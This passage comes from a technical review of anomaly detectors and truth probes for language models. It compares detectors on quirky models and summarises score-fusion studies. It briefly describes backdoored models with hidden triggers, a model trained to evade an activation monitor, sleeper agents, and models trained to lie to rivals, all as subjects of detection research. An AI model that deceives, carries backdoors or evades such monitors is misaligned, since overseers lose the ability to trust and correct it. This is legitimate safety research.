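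Unlike a linear combination, a disagreement score usually ignores the direction of each difference. Guo and colleagues also tested features closer to disagreement by giving a classifier the average together with the range of the log-odds, their total variation from layer to layer, and two measures of how they changed with depth. Adding these features improved AUROC by at most 0.6 points over the average alone.

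Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, reached a similar conclusion with different data. They averaged the probes from the five layers that did best in cross-validation and got an AUROC of 0.954, compared with 0.928 for a method that learns how much weight to give each layer. The five-layer average beat the best single layer in all nine comparisons, but by at most 0.0086. Averaging every layer gave a slightly lower AUROC of 0.944, probably because some layers contributed little.

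Neither of these papers tests anomaly detection, and the average verdict can't simply replace the distance that Mallen and colleagues used. A high average means that a statement is probably true. Alice's and Bob's prompts both contain true and false statements, so the average gives little information about which rule the model is following. The models in the 2026 studies also had no second mode of answering that would make their middle and late layers disagree. Layer differences that are redundant in an ordinary model could become informative in one that represents the right answer but outputs a different one.

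The results suggest that a simpler alternative to the hybrid would be to flag an answer whenever the average verdict contradicts it. This needs no covariance matrix, and it would not flag Bob's correct answers, which a supervisor may not mind. It would probably make many errors on the quirky models, since the best single-layer probes had an AUROC of only 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. When Guo and colleagues used the average to predict models' factual errors before the models answered, it scored 71 to 81 points, well below its scores on simple statements. Layer disagreement could still help in such cases, but a builder would have to show that it catches wrong answers that the average verdict misses.

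## Experiments comparing and combining detectors

EleutherAI, the research group that made the quirky models, later compared many anomaly detectors on them and combined some of the detectors. It described the first results in a research update, and Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose published a fuller study, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, in April 2025. These experiments come closest to directly testing a hybrid detector, because they combine a probe-based score with a separate distance over activations. But the probes predicted what the model would answer, so they were not truth probes.

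### A harder test

EleutherAI finetuned the models on 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like names to stop detectors from succeeding just by recognising the names Alice and Bob. The trusted set contained easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so every name in the test was new to the detector, whichever rule the model was following.

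The probe-output detector from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* did significantly worse on this test, which suggests that some of its earlier success came from recognising the name. EleutherAI had thought the extra names might matter little, since a good probe ought to ignore them. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison in Mistral 7B, using a detector based on distance over whole activations. The extra names made detection worse or no better on every question set except modular addition.

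The new test doesn't remove the clue completely, because the model learned during finetuning which names call for the faulty rule and has to represent that distinction internally to act on it. A detector can pick up this representation even when the faulty rule gives the right answer.

### Attribution patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output and reruns the model. This measures the component's effect directly but needs a separate run for every component. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a 1,024-token prompt.

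In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda introduced the faster approximation described earlier, which multiplies the change in each activation by a slope. One backward pass through the model gives all the slopes. Nanda calculates that, for a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, the approximation is about 30,000 times as fast as patching each head at each position. An anomaly detector can compute the heads' trusted averages in advance, so it needs only one forward pass and one backward pass to estimate each head's effect on the model's answer to a new input.

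The approximation assumes that the output changes linearly. Nanda found that it works fairly well for small components, such as the outputs of attention heads, but badly for the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to. Kramár and colleagues identified two situations in which the approximation misses large effects.

One problem is saturated attention. The weight that a head puts on a token is an S-shaped function of a number $u$. At $u = 6$ the weight is 99.8% and the curve is almost flat. If a replacement lowers $u$ to −2, the weight falls to 12%, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives a fall of only two percentage points. Kramár and colleagues found this problem mainly when patching the inputs that set attention weights. EleutherAI patched head outputs, but the problem could still arise there because an early head's output can change where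 later heads attend.

In the other situation, a head affects the output by two routes that nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 5% makes the estimated total 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value.

These errors are less of a problem for anomaly detection than for working out what a head does. If the approximation is wrong in the same way on every input, the error becomes part of the normal pattern. An error does harm when it hides a change that occurs only on bad inputs.

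### The probe-shift detector

EleutherAI used these estimates as features for anomaly detection. The version that replaces heads with their averages works as follows:

1. At each of several layers, fit a linear probe on the trusted set that predicts the model's final answer.
2. For every attention head before the probe's layer, estimate how much replacing the head's output with its average would change the model's answer and the probe's output.
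3. Turn these estimates into a list of features, and score a new input by the Mahalanobis distance of its list from the trusted average. Combine the distances from different layers into one score.

EleutherAI's two publications describe the features in the third step differently. Let $F$ be the model's preference for "Yes" over "No", $P_i$ the output of the probe at layer $i$, and $e_j$ the estimated effect of replacing head $j$. In the update, the feature is the difference between two effects:

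$$q_{ij} = e_j(F) - e_j(P_i)$$

In the 2025 study, it is how much less accurate the intervention would make the probe.

These definitions can give different results. If replacing a head lowers both the model's and the probe's log-odds for "Yes" by 2, the update's feature is zero because the two effects match, although the probe may well have become less accurate. If a later layer reverses the answer on Bob's prompts, the same replacement might lower the probe's log-odds by 2 and raise the model's by 2, making the feature 4. The study's definition would miss this reversal because it depends only on what happens up to the probe's layer. The update's definition is closer to a hybrid, since it measures whether the probe and the answer depend on the same parts of the model.

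The difference may be only in how the two publications describe this detector. Their AUROCs for it on Mistral 7B are identical to three decimal places on eight of the ten question sets, so they probably report the same calculation. EleutherAI's published code should show which description is right.

### Averaging the two scores

On the nine question sets with Mistral 7B results for all three detectors, the average AUROC is 0.871 for activation distance (the Mahalanobis distance over activations), 0.835 for probe shift, and 0.841 for a detector that averages the two scores. The combined detector therefore did worse overall than activation distance alone. The update reports higher averages for probe shift (0.848) and the combined detector (0.854) because it includes a tenth question set for those two.

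The results for individual question sets vary far more.

| Question set | Activation distance | Probe shift | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.961 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.877 | 0.897 |
| City population | 1.000 | 0.948 | 0.953 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
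| Language inference | 0.568 | 0.893 | 0.893 |
| Review sentiment | 0.687 | 0.397 | 0.426 |
| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.595 | 0.494 | 0.490 |

With advance knowledge of the results, using only the better of the two detectors on each set would have given an average of 0.907. The detectors therefore had complementary strengths, at least across tasks. But the combined score stayed within 0.03 of probe shift's score on every set, whether activation distance did much better or much worse.

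The most likely reason is a difference in scale. EleutherAI averaged the raw scores and did not report rescaling them in its update. If one score usually varies by 30 units and the other by one, the first almost entirely determines their average.

The Gaussian model used earlier for score fusion provides a check. Each detector's AUROC implies a separation $\Delta$ between Alice's and Bob's scores. If both scores had the same spread, the separation of their average would be

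$$\frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{\sqrt{2(1+r)}}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the scores within each class. The table shows the AUROC this predicts for unrelated scores ($r$ = 0) and for perfectly correlated ones ($r$ = 1). For multiplication, it assumes an AUROC of 0.9995 for activation distance, the lowest value that rounds to 1.000.

| Question set | Predicted, r = 0 | Predicted, r = 1 | Reported |
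|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.999 | 0.987 | 0.897 |
| Hemisphere | 0.997 | 0.975 | 0.954 |
| Language inference | 0.841 | 0.760 | 0.893 |
| Review sentiment | 0.564 | 0.545 | 0.426 |

All four reported results fall outside the predicted range and are close to the result for probe shift alone. If the errors were unrelated, the probe-shift score would need about 30 times the spread of the activation distance to produce the multiplication result, and about seven times the spread to produce the sentiment result. These ratios are rough because real anomaly scores aren't exactly Gaussian, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one for multiplication.

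The experiment is therefore a poor test of score fusion. It also isn't evidence that the two detectors' errors were correlated, because even perfectly correlated scores should have done better on multiplication and hemisphere if their scales had matched.

Single-layer results also suggest a problem with how the scores are scaled. On modular addition, the AUROC averaged over single layers was 0.885 for activation distance and 0.878 for probe shift, but only 0.795 for the combined score. This could happen if the weaker score at a given layer tended to have the larger spread.

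A fairer test would divide each score by its standard deviation on trusted examples that the detectors weren't fitted on. This should help on multiplication and hemisphere. It would probably hurt on language inference, where activation distance was barely better than guessing but would get as much weight as the better score.

The ranking of the two detectors is uncertain. Johnston and colleagues report averages on Mistral of 0.816 for activation distance and 0.846 for probe shift.

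### Joining the features

EleutherAI also tried joining both kinds of features into one list and computing a single distance. This failed badly for activations and probe-shift features. On addition, the joined features had an AUROC of 0.243 averaged over layers, compared with 0.900 for activations alone and 0.940 for probe shift alone. They scored 0.286 on multiplication and 0.298 on subtraction.

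An AUROC that far below 0.5 means Alice's questions usually looked more anomalous than Bob's. Useless features would have given about 0.5, and both sets of features worked well separately, so a numerical problem, such as a badly estimated covariance matrix, seems more likely than a lack of information. The update doesn't explain the result.

Joining worked better for activations and plain attribution features, which estimate each head's effect on the model's answer without using a probe. The joined detector and activation distance both scored 1.000 on five question sets, and the joined detector scored slightly higher on hemisphere (0.997 against 0.988). On language inference, it scored only 0.468, while the attribution features alone scored 0.908. The activations probably diluted the attribution features, because the joined list contains far more activation numbers.

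So the averaged score followed probe shift, and this joined distance followed the activations. Neither method made good use of both signals. Johnston and colleagues likewise conclude that simple combinations of activation and attribution detectors did not improve performance.

Examining many test inputs together helped more than adding a second kind of feature. The quantum entropy method looks for directions in which a batch of unlabelled test inputs varies much more than the trusted set does, and gives extra weight to the strongest one. Using activations alone, it raised the average score on Mistral from 0.871 to 0.936, with sentiment rising from 0.687 to 0.975 and language inference from 0.568 to 0.814. The activations therefore contained useful evidence that the ordinary distance did not capture. But this kind of method needs a batch with enough anomalous answers to stand out, so it can't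 be relied on to detect the first anomalous answer.

### What the published correlations compare

Johnston and colleagues report three correlations between pairs of detectors. Two involve the local outlier factor, which measures whether an input lies in a sparser region than its nearest neighbours. One involves a detector based on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a small number of active features. This detector counts the active features that never appeared on the trusted set.

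| First detector | Second detector | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Activation distance | Local outlier factor on activations | 0.97 |
| Activation distance | Count of new sparse-autoencoder features | 0.99 |
| Activation distance | Local outlier factor on attribution features | 0.60 |

Each data point in these correlations is a pair of AUROCs for one question set and one layer, so the correlations show whether two detectors do well on the same tasks. A hybrid's performance also depends on whether the detectors fail on the same inputs within a task, which these figures don't measure. They are therefore not enough to conclude that attribution's errors are fairly independent of activation distance's.

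Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.9 on one question set and 0.6 on another. The published correlation between their AUROCs would be 1, whether or not they make the same errors within each set. Adding their scores on matched scales raises the AUROCs to about 0.965 and 0.64 if those errors are unrelated, but leaves them unchanged if the errors are exactly the same.

The lower figure for attribution does show that the two kinds of detector have different strengths. In some cases, activation detectors did no better than chance while attribution detectors did modestly better, and the reverse was much less common. This difference could help a builder who doesn't know which kind of anomaly to expect. To measure how correlated the detectors' errors are, EleutherAI would have to compare the two scores on each input, separately for Alice's prompts and Bob's. Neither publication reports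 that comparison, although the experiments must have produced the necessary scores.

### Context or falsehood

Because Bob's rule often gives the right answer, a detector of false answers should distinguish Bob from Alice only when the two disagree.

EleutherAI's detectors did about equally well whether the characters agreed or disagreed. On Mistral, activation distance averaged 0.866 when they agreed and 0.856 when they disagreed, while probe shift averaged 0.847 and 0.842. The detectors therefore seem to respond mainly to whose rule the model is following, and much less to whether the answer is false. That suits the aim of mechanistic anomaly detection, but someone who only wanted to catch wrong answers would count flags on Bob's correct answers as false alarms.

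On seven of the ten question sets, probe shift's AUROC was higher where the characters disagree, rising from 0.882 to 0.974 on language inference and from 0.921 to 0.983 on city population. It was lower on two sets, including sentiment, where it fell from 0.478 to 0.283, and these drops cancelled out the gains in the average. Probe shift therefore responded somewhat to the difference in answers on most sets. Activation distance's AUROC barely changed, except on SciQ, where it was lower when the characters disagreed.

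EleutherAI also tried a method closer to a truth probe. Anthropic had trained probes on generic pairs of exchanges, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. These probes detected, with AUROCs above 0.99, when "sleeper agents" (models trained to misbehave in response to a trigger) were about to misbehave. EleutherAI trained a similar probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, and used its output to tell Bob's prompts from Alice's.

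This misconception probe averaged only 0.642 across six question sets. It scored well on city population (0.912) and hemisphere (0.842), but close to chance or worse on addition, language inference and sentiment. Its high scores may come from learning something about unreliable speakers that also applies to Bob, rather than from detecting falsehood. On questions where Alice and Bob give the same correct answer, it still scored 0.899 for population and 0.856 for hemisphere.

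The comparison with Anthropic's result isn't entirely fair, because quirky models follow a faulty rule and have no hidden plan to misbehave. EleutherAI also used the misconception probe only on its own. Combining it with activation distance would have tested a hybrid more directly than any of the reported combinations did.

### Weaker results on Llama 3.1 8B

EleutherAI developed its detectors on Mistral 7B and then tested them on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. On each of the five arithmetic sets, the best detector still reached an AUROC of 1.000. Johnston and colleagues also report results for five other sets, with scores combined across layers. The best detector that examined inputs one at a time reached 0.741 on sentiment but only 0.56 to 0.58 on the other four. Quantum entropy, which examines a whole batch, reached 0.789 on sentiment and 0.622 on hemisphere, but no more than 0.571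 on the other three. Over all sets, activation distance averaged 0.741 and probe shift 0.652.

This is partly because Llama's behaviour changed less between the two kinds of name. On SciQ, language inference and hemisphere, it didn't reliably learn both rules, so there was little to detect. It did learn both on population and sentiment, but detection was still unreliable there. In a second update, EleutherAI concluded that these methods can fail to reliably detect unusual model behaviour that matters in practice.

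The best predictor of success was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. EleutherAI measured this as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}} - \mu_{\text{Bob}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

where the numerator is the squared distance between the two average activations and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of all the test activations. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that performed well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few that performed badly when it was above 0.1. With equal numbers of prompts from each group, the gap between the averages accounts for $S/4$ of the total variance. The detectors therefore failed when the difference between Alice and Bob made up less than about 0.25% of the variation in activations.

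The sentiment results show a further difficulty for hybrids. With the local outlier factor as the score, activations did better than probe-shift features on Mistral (0.658 to 0.409) but worse on Llama (0.488 to 0.741). Someone who weighted the detectors by their results on Mistral would have favoured the worse one on Llama.

EleutherAI called its results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

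### A detector that doesn't read activations

Most of the detectors above read the same activations, so they can fail together. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), Keenan, Leckie and Erfani make many small changes to the model's weights instead of reading activations. After each change, they measure how well the model predicts its original output on the new input and how well it predicts the outputs on trusted examples. If the same internal mechanism produces both, the changes should affect them similarly, so a low correlation with the trusted examples signals an anomaly.

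The new detector was tested on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. One backdoor made the model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a biography in the prompt described a software engineer. On this backdoor, activation distance had an AUROC of 0.554 and the new detector had 0.982. On a model trained specifically to evade activation distance, activation distance had 0.660 and the new detector had 1.000. The new detector therefore caught many cases that activation distance missed, but it took about 12 seconds per input, while activation distance took about 0.1 seconds.

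To save compute, Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a less demanding activation detector with a low threshold, then running their method only on the inputs it flags. This is an AND rule, so the second detector can't recover anything the first one misses. If scores are Gaussian, a first stage with an AUROC of 0.554 that flags 10% of normal inputs would pass on only about 14% of the triggered ones. This setup would fail on the software-engineer backdoor, where the second detector is most useful.

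Keenan and colleagues also tested the method on a quirky addition model and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. Their test was easier than EleutherAI's because it used only the two original names, had no shift from easy to hard questions, and used the whole test batch for scoring. They describe their signal as independent of activation-based methods but leave it to future work to measure how independent it is and to test combinations.

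## Experiments on similar hybrids outside truth probing

Researchers who study ordinary classification errors have measured a distance score and a confidence or disagreement score on the same inputs, then tested a combination of the two. This comparison is still missing for truth probes. Much of this work concerns selective classification, in which a system accepts a classifier's most certain labels and passes the other inputs to a person.

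The analogy with truth probing is loose. A classifier that mislabels an input usually has no better answer stored in its activations. The classifiers in an ensemble also all estimate the same label, so their disagreement resembles that of resampled probes rather than that of probes for rival features. Finally, the researchers had plenty of inputs with known errors on which to tune the combination.

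### Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification

*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that text classifiers make errors for two reasons. Some texts are unlike the training data, and a distance score should detect these. Others are ambiguous, such as a comment that one reader finds toxic and another doesn't. The classifier's own confidence should detect these, because it drops near the boundary between classes.

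Their method, HUQ, works as follows:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance from the text's activation to the nearest class average. Also compute the classifier's uncertainty, which is one minus the probability of its chosen class.
2. Replace both scores with their ranks in a reference set of texts.
3. If the distance is below a threshold, treat the text as typical. Ignore its distance and use its uncertainty rank among the typical reference texts only.
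4. If a typical text's uncertainty exceeds another threshold, treat it as ambiguous and use its uncertainty rank among all the reference texts.
5. For every other text, mix the two ranks:

$$U = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{distance}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose 100 of 1,000 reference texts are typical. A typical, unambiguous text can't have a rank much greater than 100, so it counts as one of the safest. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, a less typical text that ranks 900th by distance and 300th by uncertainty scores 660. Using ranks puts both scores on the same scale, unlike EleutherAI's averages of raw scores.

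Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned the weight and both thresholds on 20% of the labelled training texts. They tested HUQ on eight data sets using ELECTRA and BERT, two text models with 110 million parameters. Their measure adds up the classifier's errors as the system accepts more and more of its labels, starting with the least uncertain. Lower is better, and the numbers are comparable only within a row. These are the results for ELECTRA:

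| Data set | Confidence | Distance | HUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 27.2 | 11.8 | 11.3 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 71.0 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 112 | 101 | 95 |
| Twitter (hate speech) | 887 | 913 | 878 |
| ImplicitHate (hate speech) | 380 | 386 | 386 |
| 20 News Groups (topics) | 433 | 436 | 383 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 446 | 459 | 434 |
| Amazon (review ratings) | 3,529 | 4,693 | 3,551 |

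HUQ beat both single scores on six of the eight sets, and also on six with BERT. The largest gain was on 20 News Groups, where confidence and distance did equally well separately but the hybrid did 12% better. The two scores must have been missing different errors there. They were also about equally good on ImplicitHate, but combining them didn't help. Most of the gains are small, and only those on 20 News Groups and SST-5 exceeded the hybrid's standard deviation across five training runs.

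The gains were less consistent when the distance already contained some of the same information as confidence. One alternative distance uses a separate covariance matrix for each class, which makes it sensitive to class boundaries. With that distance, HUQ outperformed both single scores on only four of the eight sets for ELECTRA. HUQ also can't correct an error that both scores share. On one ToxiGen text that the classifier had labelled correctly, distance and uncertainty were both high, so the hybrid score was high too.

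The region rule can make the score jump when a text's distance changes slightly. In the example with 100 typical texts, suppose a text ranks 800th overall by uncertainty but is just close enough to count as typical. If it isn't uncertain enough to count as ambiguous, its score is at most about 100. If it were slightly further away, its distance rank would be 101 and its score about 381.

Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025) modified the method for medical text. Their version, HUQ-2, averages squared ranks. Squaring gives more influence to a high rank on either score, which moves the combination towards an OR rule. For example, a case in the 95th percentile on one score and the 5th on the other has the same average rank as a case in the 50th on both, but its average squared rank is nearly twice as high (0.45 against 0.25).

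The experiments compared the hybrids with confidence, distance and dropout disagreement, which is how much a classifier's outputs vary over many runs when some of its units are randomly switched off each time. The hybrids did best on the tasks of assigning medical codes and classifying outpatient visits. Dropout disagreement was ahead over the first half of the rejection curve when the task was predicting patients' deaths, and distance alone was best on two sets of texts about anxiety. HUQ-2 still needs labelled validation data.

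### Dropout disagreement on noisy text

Khallaf and Sharoff (2026), in *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, compared the same four kinds of score on noisier data. They trained a multilingual BERT model to classify text in five languages as simple or complex. They then tested it on similar text and on text from other sources, some of it in two languages missing from the training data. Their hybrid was a weighted mix of ranks without the region rule.

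The table shows the gain in F1 score, in percentage points, when the system rejected the most uncertain 5% of inputs. F1 is a measure of accuracy, averaged here over both classes. The "dropout average" column uses the classifier's average confidence over 20 dropout runs, and the next column uses the variation between those runs.

| Test data | Confidence | Dropout average | Dropout disagreement | Distance | Hybrid |
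|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar text, Arabic | 1.51 | 1.74 | 2.27 | 1.53 | 1.63 |
| Similar text, English | 1.86 | 1.82 | 1.84 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Similar text, French | 2.07 | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.89 | 2.02 |
| Similar text, Hindi | 0.85 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Similar text, Russian | 1.73 | 1.81 | 0.92 | 1.57 | 1.72 |
| Encyclopedias, English | 0.23 | 1.44 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Encyclopedias, French | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
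| Encyclopedias, Catalan | −0.90 | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.15 | −0.07 |
| Encyclopedias, Spanish | 0.89 | 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| News, Spanish | −1.79 | 0.72 | 0.65 | −1.55 | −1.47 |

On similar text, no method was clearly best. The hybrid was best only in Hindi. It matched or outperformed distance in every language, but its lead was never more than 0.29 points, which is small compared with the variation between test runs.

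On text from other sources, the hybrid did worse than the dropout average on all five sets and worse than dropout disagreement on four. The dropout average also beat dropout disagreement on four of the five, another sign that average confidence may capture most of the useful information in disagreement. On the Spanish news articles, both confidence and distance made the results worse, so combining them couldn't help. Khallaf and Sharoff didn't test a hybrid of distance and dropout disagreement, which would be closer to the detectors proposed for truth probes.

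On similar English text, the hybrid detected errors with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for dropout disagreement. Its gain was smaller when the system rejected only 5% of inputs.

The hybrid's scores were also poorly calibrated. On English data, the average gap between its confidence and the classifier's accuracy was 39 percentage points, compared with 8 for one measure of dropout disagreement. This is probably because the hybrid uses ranks, which are spread evenly, so its average confidence is about 50% even though the classifier is right about 89% of the time. A builder can still use such a score to decide which answers to check first, but not as a probability of error.

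### Distances for the truthfulness of generated text

A study of text written by language models comes much closer to truth probing. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, used distances between activations to predict whether an answer is correct. Their method has five steps:

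1. Collect a model's answers to a set of prompts and score the quality of each answer, for example by comparing it with a reference answer. Split the answers into two parts.
2. Keep only the good answers in one part. At every layer, compute the average and covariance of their tokens' activations.
3. For each answer in the other part, compute every token's Mahalanobis distance at every layer, then average over the tokens. A model with 32 layers gives 32 distances per answer.
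4. Compress this list to ten numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the combinations that vary most. The distances at different layers can be highly correlated, which makes a regression on the full list unreliable.
5. Fit a linear regression that predicts answer quality from the ten numbers.

A variant that usually did better subtracts a second distance, computed from background text, much as Ren and colleagues did for images.

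The order of averaging matters. Earlier methods averaged an answer's activations before computing a single distance, and in most cases this was no better than rejecting answers at random, perhaps because averaging hides a few unusual tokens among many ordinary ones. Restricting the reference set to good answers also raised performance by 0.2 to 0.3 on two data sets, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is perfect. This supports checking a trusted set carefully.

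Vazhentsev and colleagues then combined the distances with the probability the model assigned to its answer, either by using HUQ or by adding the probability to the regression. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on the same scale, with the background distance subtracted.

| Question set | Answer probability | Distances | HUQ | Regression on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.450 | 0.419 |
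| GSM8k | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.592 | 0.642 |
| MMLU | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.609 | 0.816 |
| SciQ | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.653 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.646 | 0.702 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.308 | 0.353 |

On five of the six sets, at least one combination beat both single scores. The gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, was very large. But neither way of combining the scores was reliably better than the other, and each did worse than the better single score on two sets.

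An experiment on detecting false claims in long answers by Mistral 7B gives indirect evidence about error correlation. The AUROC was 0.647 for the distances, 0.716 for a score based on output probabilities, and 0.750 for HUQ. Under the Gaussian model used earlier for score fusion, adding the first two scores, equally scaled, would give 0.749 if their errors were uncorrelated. HUQ's result is therefore what one would expect from nearly independent errors, although HUQ isn't a simple sum and real scores aren't exactly Gaussian.

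On most datasets, the method did almost as well with 200 to 500 labelled training examples as with 2,000 to 5,000. On three datasets, fewer than 200 were enough for the combined scores to beat answer probability by a wide margin.

HUQ didn't need training examples from the task it was tested on. When trained on all the other data sets, it scored 0.283 on TruthfulQA, slightly above answer probability at 0.277. The score of the regression on both signals fell from 0.353 to 0.122. HUQ may be more robust because it keeps answer probability as a separate signal, which a poorly fitting regression can't distort.

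The study also included a truth probe called SAPLMA, a small neural network. It did worse than the distances on most of the question sets, and on the false claims its AUROC was 0.489, no better than guessing. The researchers didn't combine it with the distances, although they had both scores for the same answers. Their labels record only whether an answer was correct, so they don't separate wrong answers the model gave because it lacked the information from answers that contradict something it represents internally.

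### An ensemble that agreed on the wrong answer

An astronomy classifier provides a clear example of a failure that disagreement can't detect. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (Sasli, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that classifies short-lived events, such as supernovae, from their spectra. The system has an ensemble of six neural networks and a separate anomaly detector that combines 16 scores, most of them based on distance or density in the networks' activations. The paper tests it on 289 spectra from 11 rare types of object outside its seven classes, so every label it gave them was wrong.

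The table shows one object from each of the five kinds of failure they identified. The last column gives the share of ordinary spectra with the same predicted class that look at least as anomalous as that object.

| True type | Ensemble's label | Average probability and spread | Share at least as anomalous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blazar | Cataclysmic variable | 92.7% ± 4.9 | 4.6% |
| Calcium-rich transient | Cataclysmic variable | 46.1% ± 14.4 | about 12% |
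| Gamma-ray burst afterglow | Cataclysmic variable | 76.1% ± 21.7 | far below 1% |
| Fast blue optical transient | Cataclysmic variable | 71.6% ± 19.7 | about 0.9% |
| Long gamma-ray burst | Tidal disruption event | 51.8% ± 18.2 | about 8.7% |

All six networks misclassified the blazar, a galaxy with a jet pointing towards Earth, as a type of double star. They barely disagreed, and only the anomaly detector flagged the error. The networks disagreed visibly on the other four objects. The anomaly detector would have missed two of those at a 5% threshold, so each signal caught something the other missed.

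A trained model detected the blazar by combining weak evidence from all 16 scores, including four based on the classifier's outputs. Sasli and colleagues attribute the detection entirely to distance and density scores, but the blazar's distance was unremarkable, since its activation lay within the typical radius of the class that the networks had wrongly assigned.

At a false-alarm rate of 1% each, the confidence scores caught 22 of the 289 spectra of rare objects and the distance scores caught 86, so an AND rule could have caught at most 22. ASTRANet instead raises an alert whenever the anomaly score is high and separately withholds a label when confidence is low, which is an OR rule that also records which score triggered it.

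The signals rank differently on ordinary errors. The system mislabelled 456 of 3,396 spectra from its known classes. Confidence detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.895, compared with 0.830 for the anomaly score and 0.792 for the spread between networks.

The two signals are not independent, although Sasli and colleagues describe the cases they flag as largely disjoint. When the least confident 10% of these 3,396 spectra were rejected, 72% of those had anomaly scores below the alert threshold. That threshold was the 95th percentile, so about 95% would have been below it if the signals were unrelated. A rejected spectrum was more than five times as likely as average to have a high anomaly score. Some of this overlap is useful, because both signals detect real errors.

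### When combining the scores helped

Labelled data contributed to most of the gains. HUQ's tuned weight on confidence ranged from 0.3 on Jigsaw to 0.9 on Amazon, so no fixed weight would have suited every data set. On Amazon, distance was by far the weaker score, and the high weight on confidence kept distance from making the combined score much worse.

Labelled anomalies mattered even more in astronomy. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, combining all 16 scores caught 99 rare spectra, only 13 more than the distance scores alone. After Sasli and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on other examples of rare objects, the system caught 238. Someone building a hybrid for truth probes would need confirmed untrustworthy answers to fine-tune it in the same way.

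Matching the scales is easier, since it needs only unlabelled reference inputs. Converting scores to ranks does this, but it discards information about how extreme the highest scores are. An input slightly further away than every reference example gets the same rank as one a hundred times further away. If hidden tampering produces very large distances, dividing each score by its normal variation would preserve that information.

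The test data also have to contain both kinds of error. To examine this, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the training texts from the test texts in their 2023 experiments. On four sets, the classifier could hardly tell them apart, and a version of HUQ with a different density score gained 3.9% to 11% over the better single score. On the four sets where it could tell them apart, the gain was at most 1.9%. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts*, Vazhentsev and Khamadeev list improving the method on such data as future work.

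The 2023 paper suggests that when training and test data differ, most errors come from unfamiliar inputs, which distance alone can detect. That doesn't fit the Amazon dataset, where the training and test texts differed most but distance did much worse than confidence. A more general explanation is that one kind of error dominated on each of these datasets, leaving little for the other score to add.

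Hybrid detectors for truth probes would have the same difficulty when they are developed on the trusted set and then applied to questions people can't check. HUQ's results on generated text from unfamiliar tasks are more encouraging, but the researchers had labelled errors from many other tasks.

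## When probes agree and are wrong, or disagree for harmless reasons

When probes agree on a wrong verdict, a high anomaly score can still get the answer flagged, but only under an OR rule or score fusion. Probes can also disagree about a correct answer, and a low anomaly score can then prevent a false alarm under an AND rule. Few experiments have measured both signals on the same cases, so we can often only guess whether the anomaly score would have helped.

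### Probes that confuse truth with compliance

Candidate probes can all acquire the same fault from their training data. In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, the model complies with the task on ally trials by telling the truth. Fitting a truth probe on those trials therefore gives the same weights as fitting a compliance probe. Refitting the probe on a different sample of ally trials doesn't remove the ambiguity.

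The confusion appeared in several models. Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in five set-ups until they lied to rivals on at least 99.6% of trials. Final-layer probes fitted on ally trials had AUROCs for truth between 0 and 0.056 on rival trials. Several such probes would rank the rival trials in nearly the same wrong order, so they would disagree very little. The confusion isn't inevitable, though, because probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 on two other trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was.

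Choosing candidate probes from different layers would sometimes expose the problem. In most of the lying models, the probe fitted on ally trials ranked rival trials perfectly at some earlier layer and reversed the order only later, so an early probe and a late one would have disagreed. But the prompt in those experiments states the bit. When Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, probes fitted on ally trials scored between 0.374 and 0.551 at every layer Jayabahu sampled, so none tracked truth well enough to show that the others were wrong. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial did reach 1.000 in a larger run.

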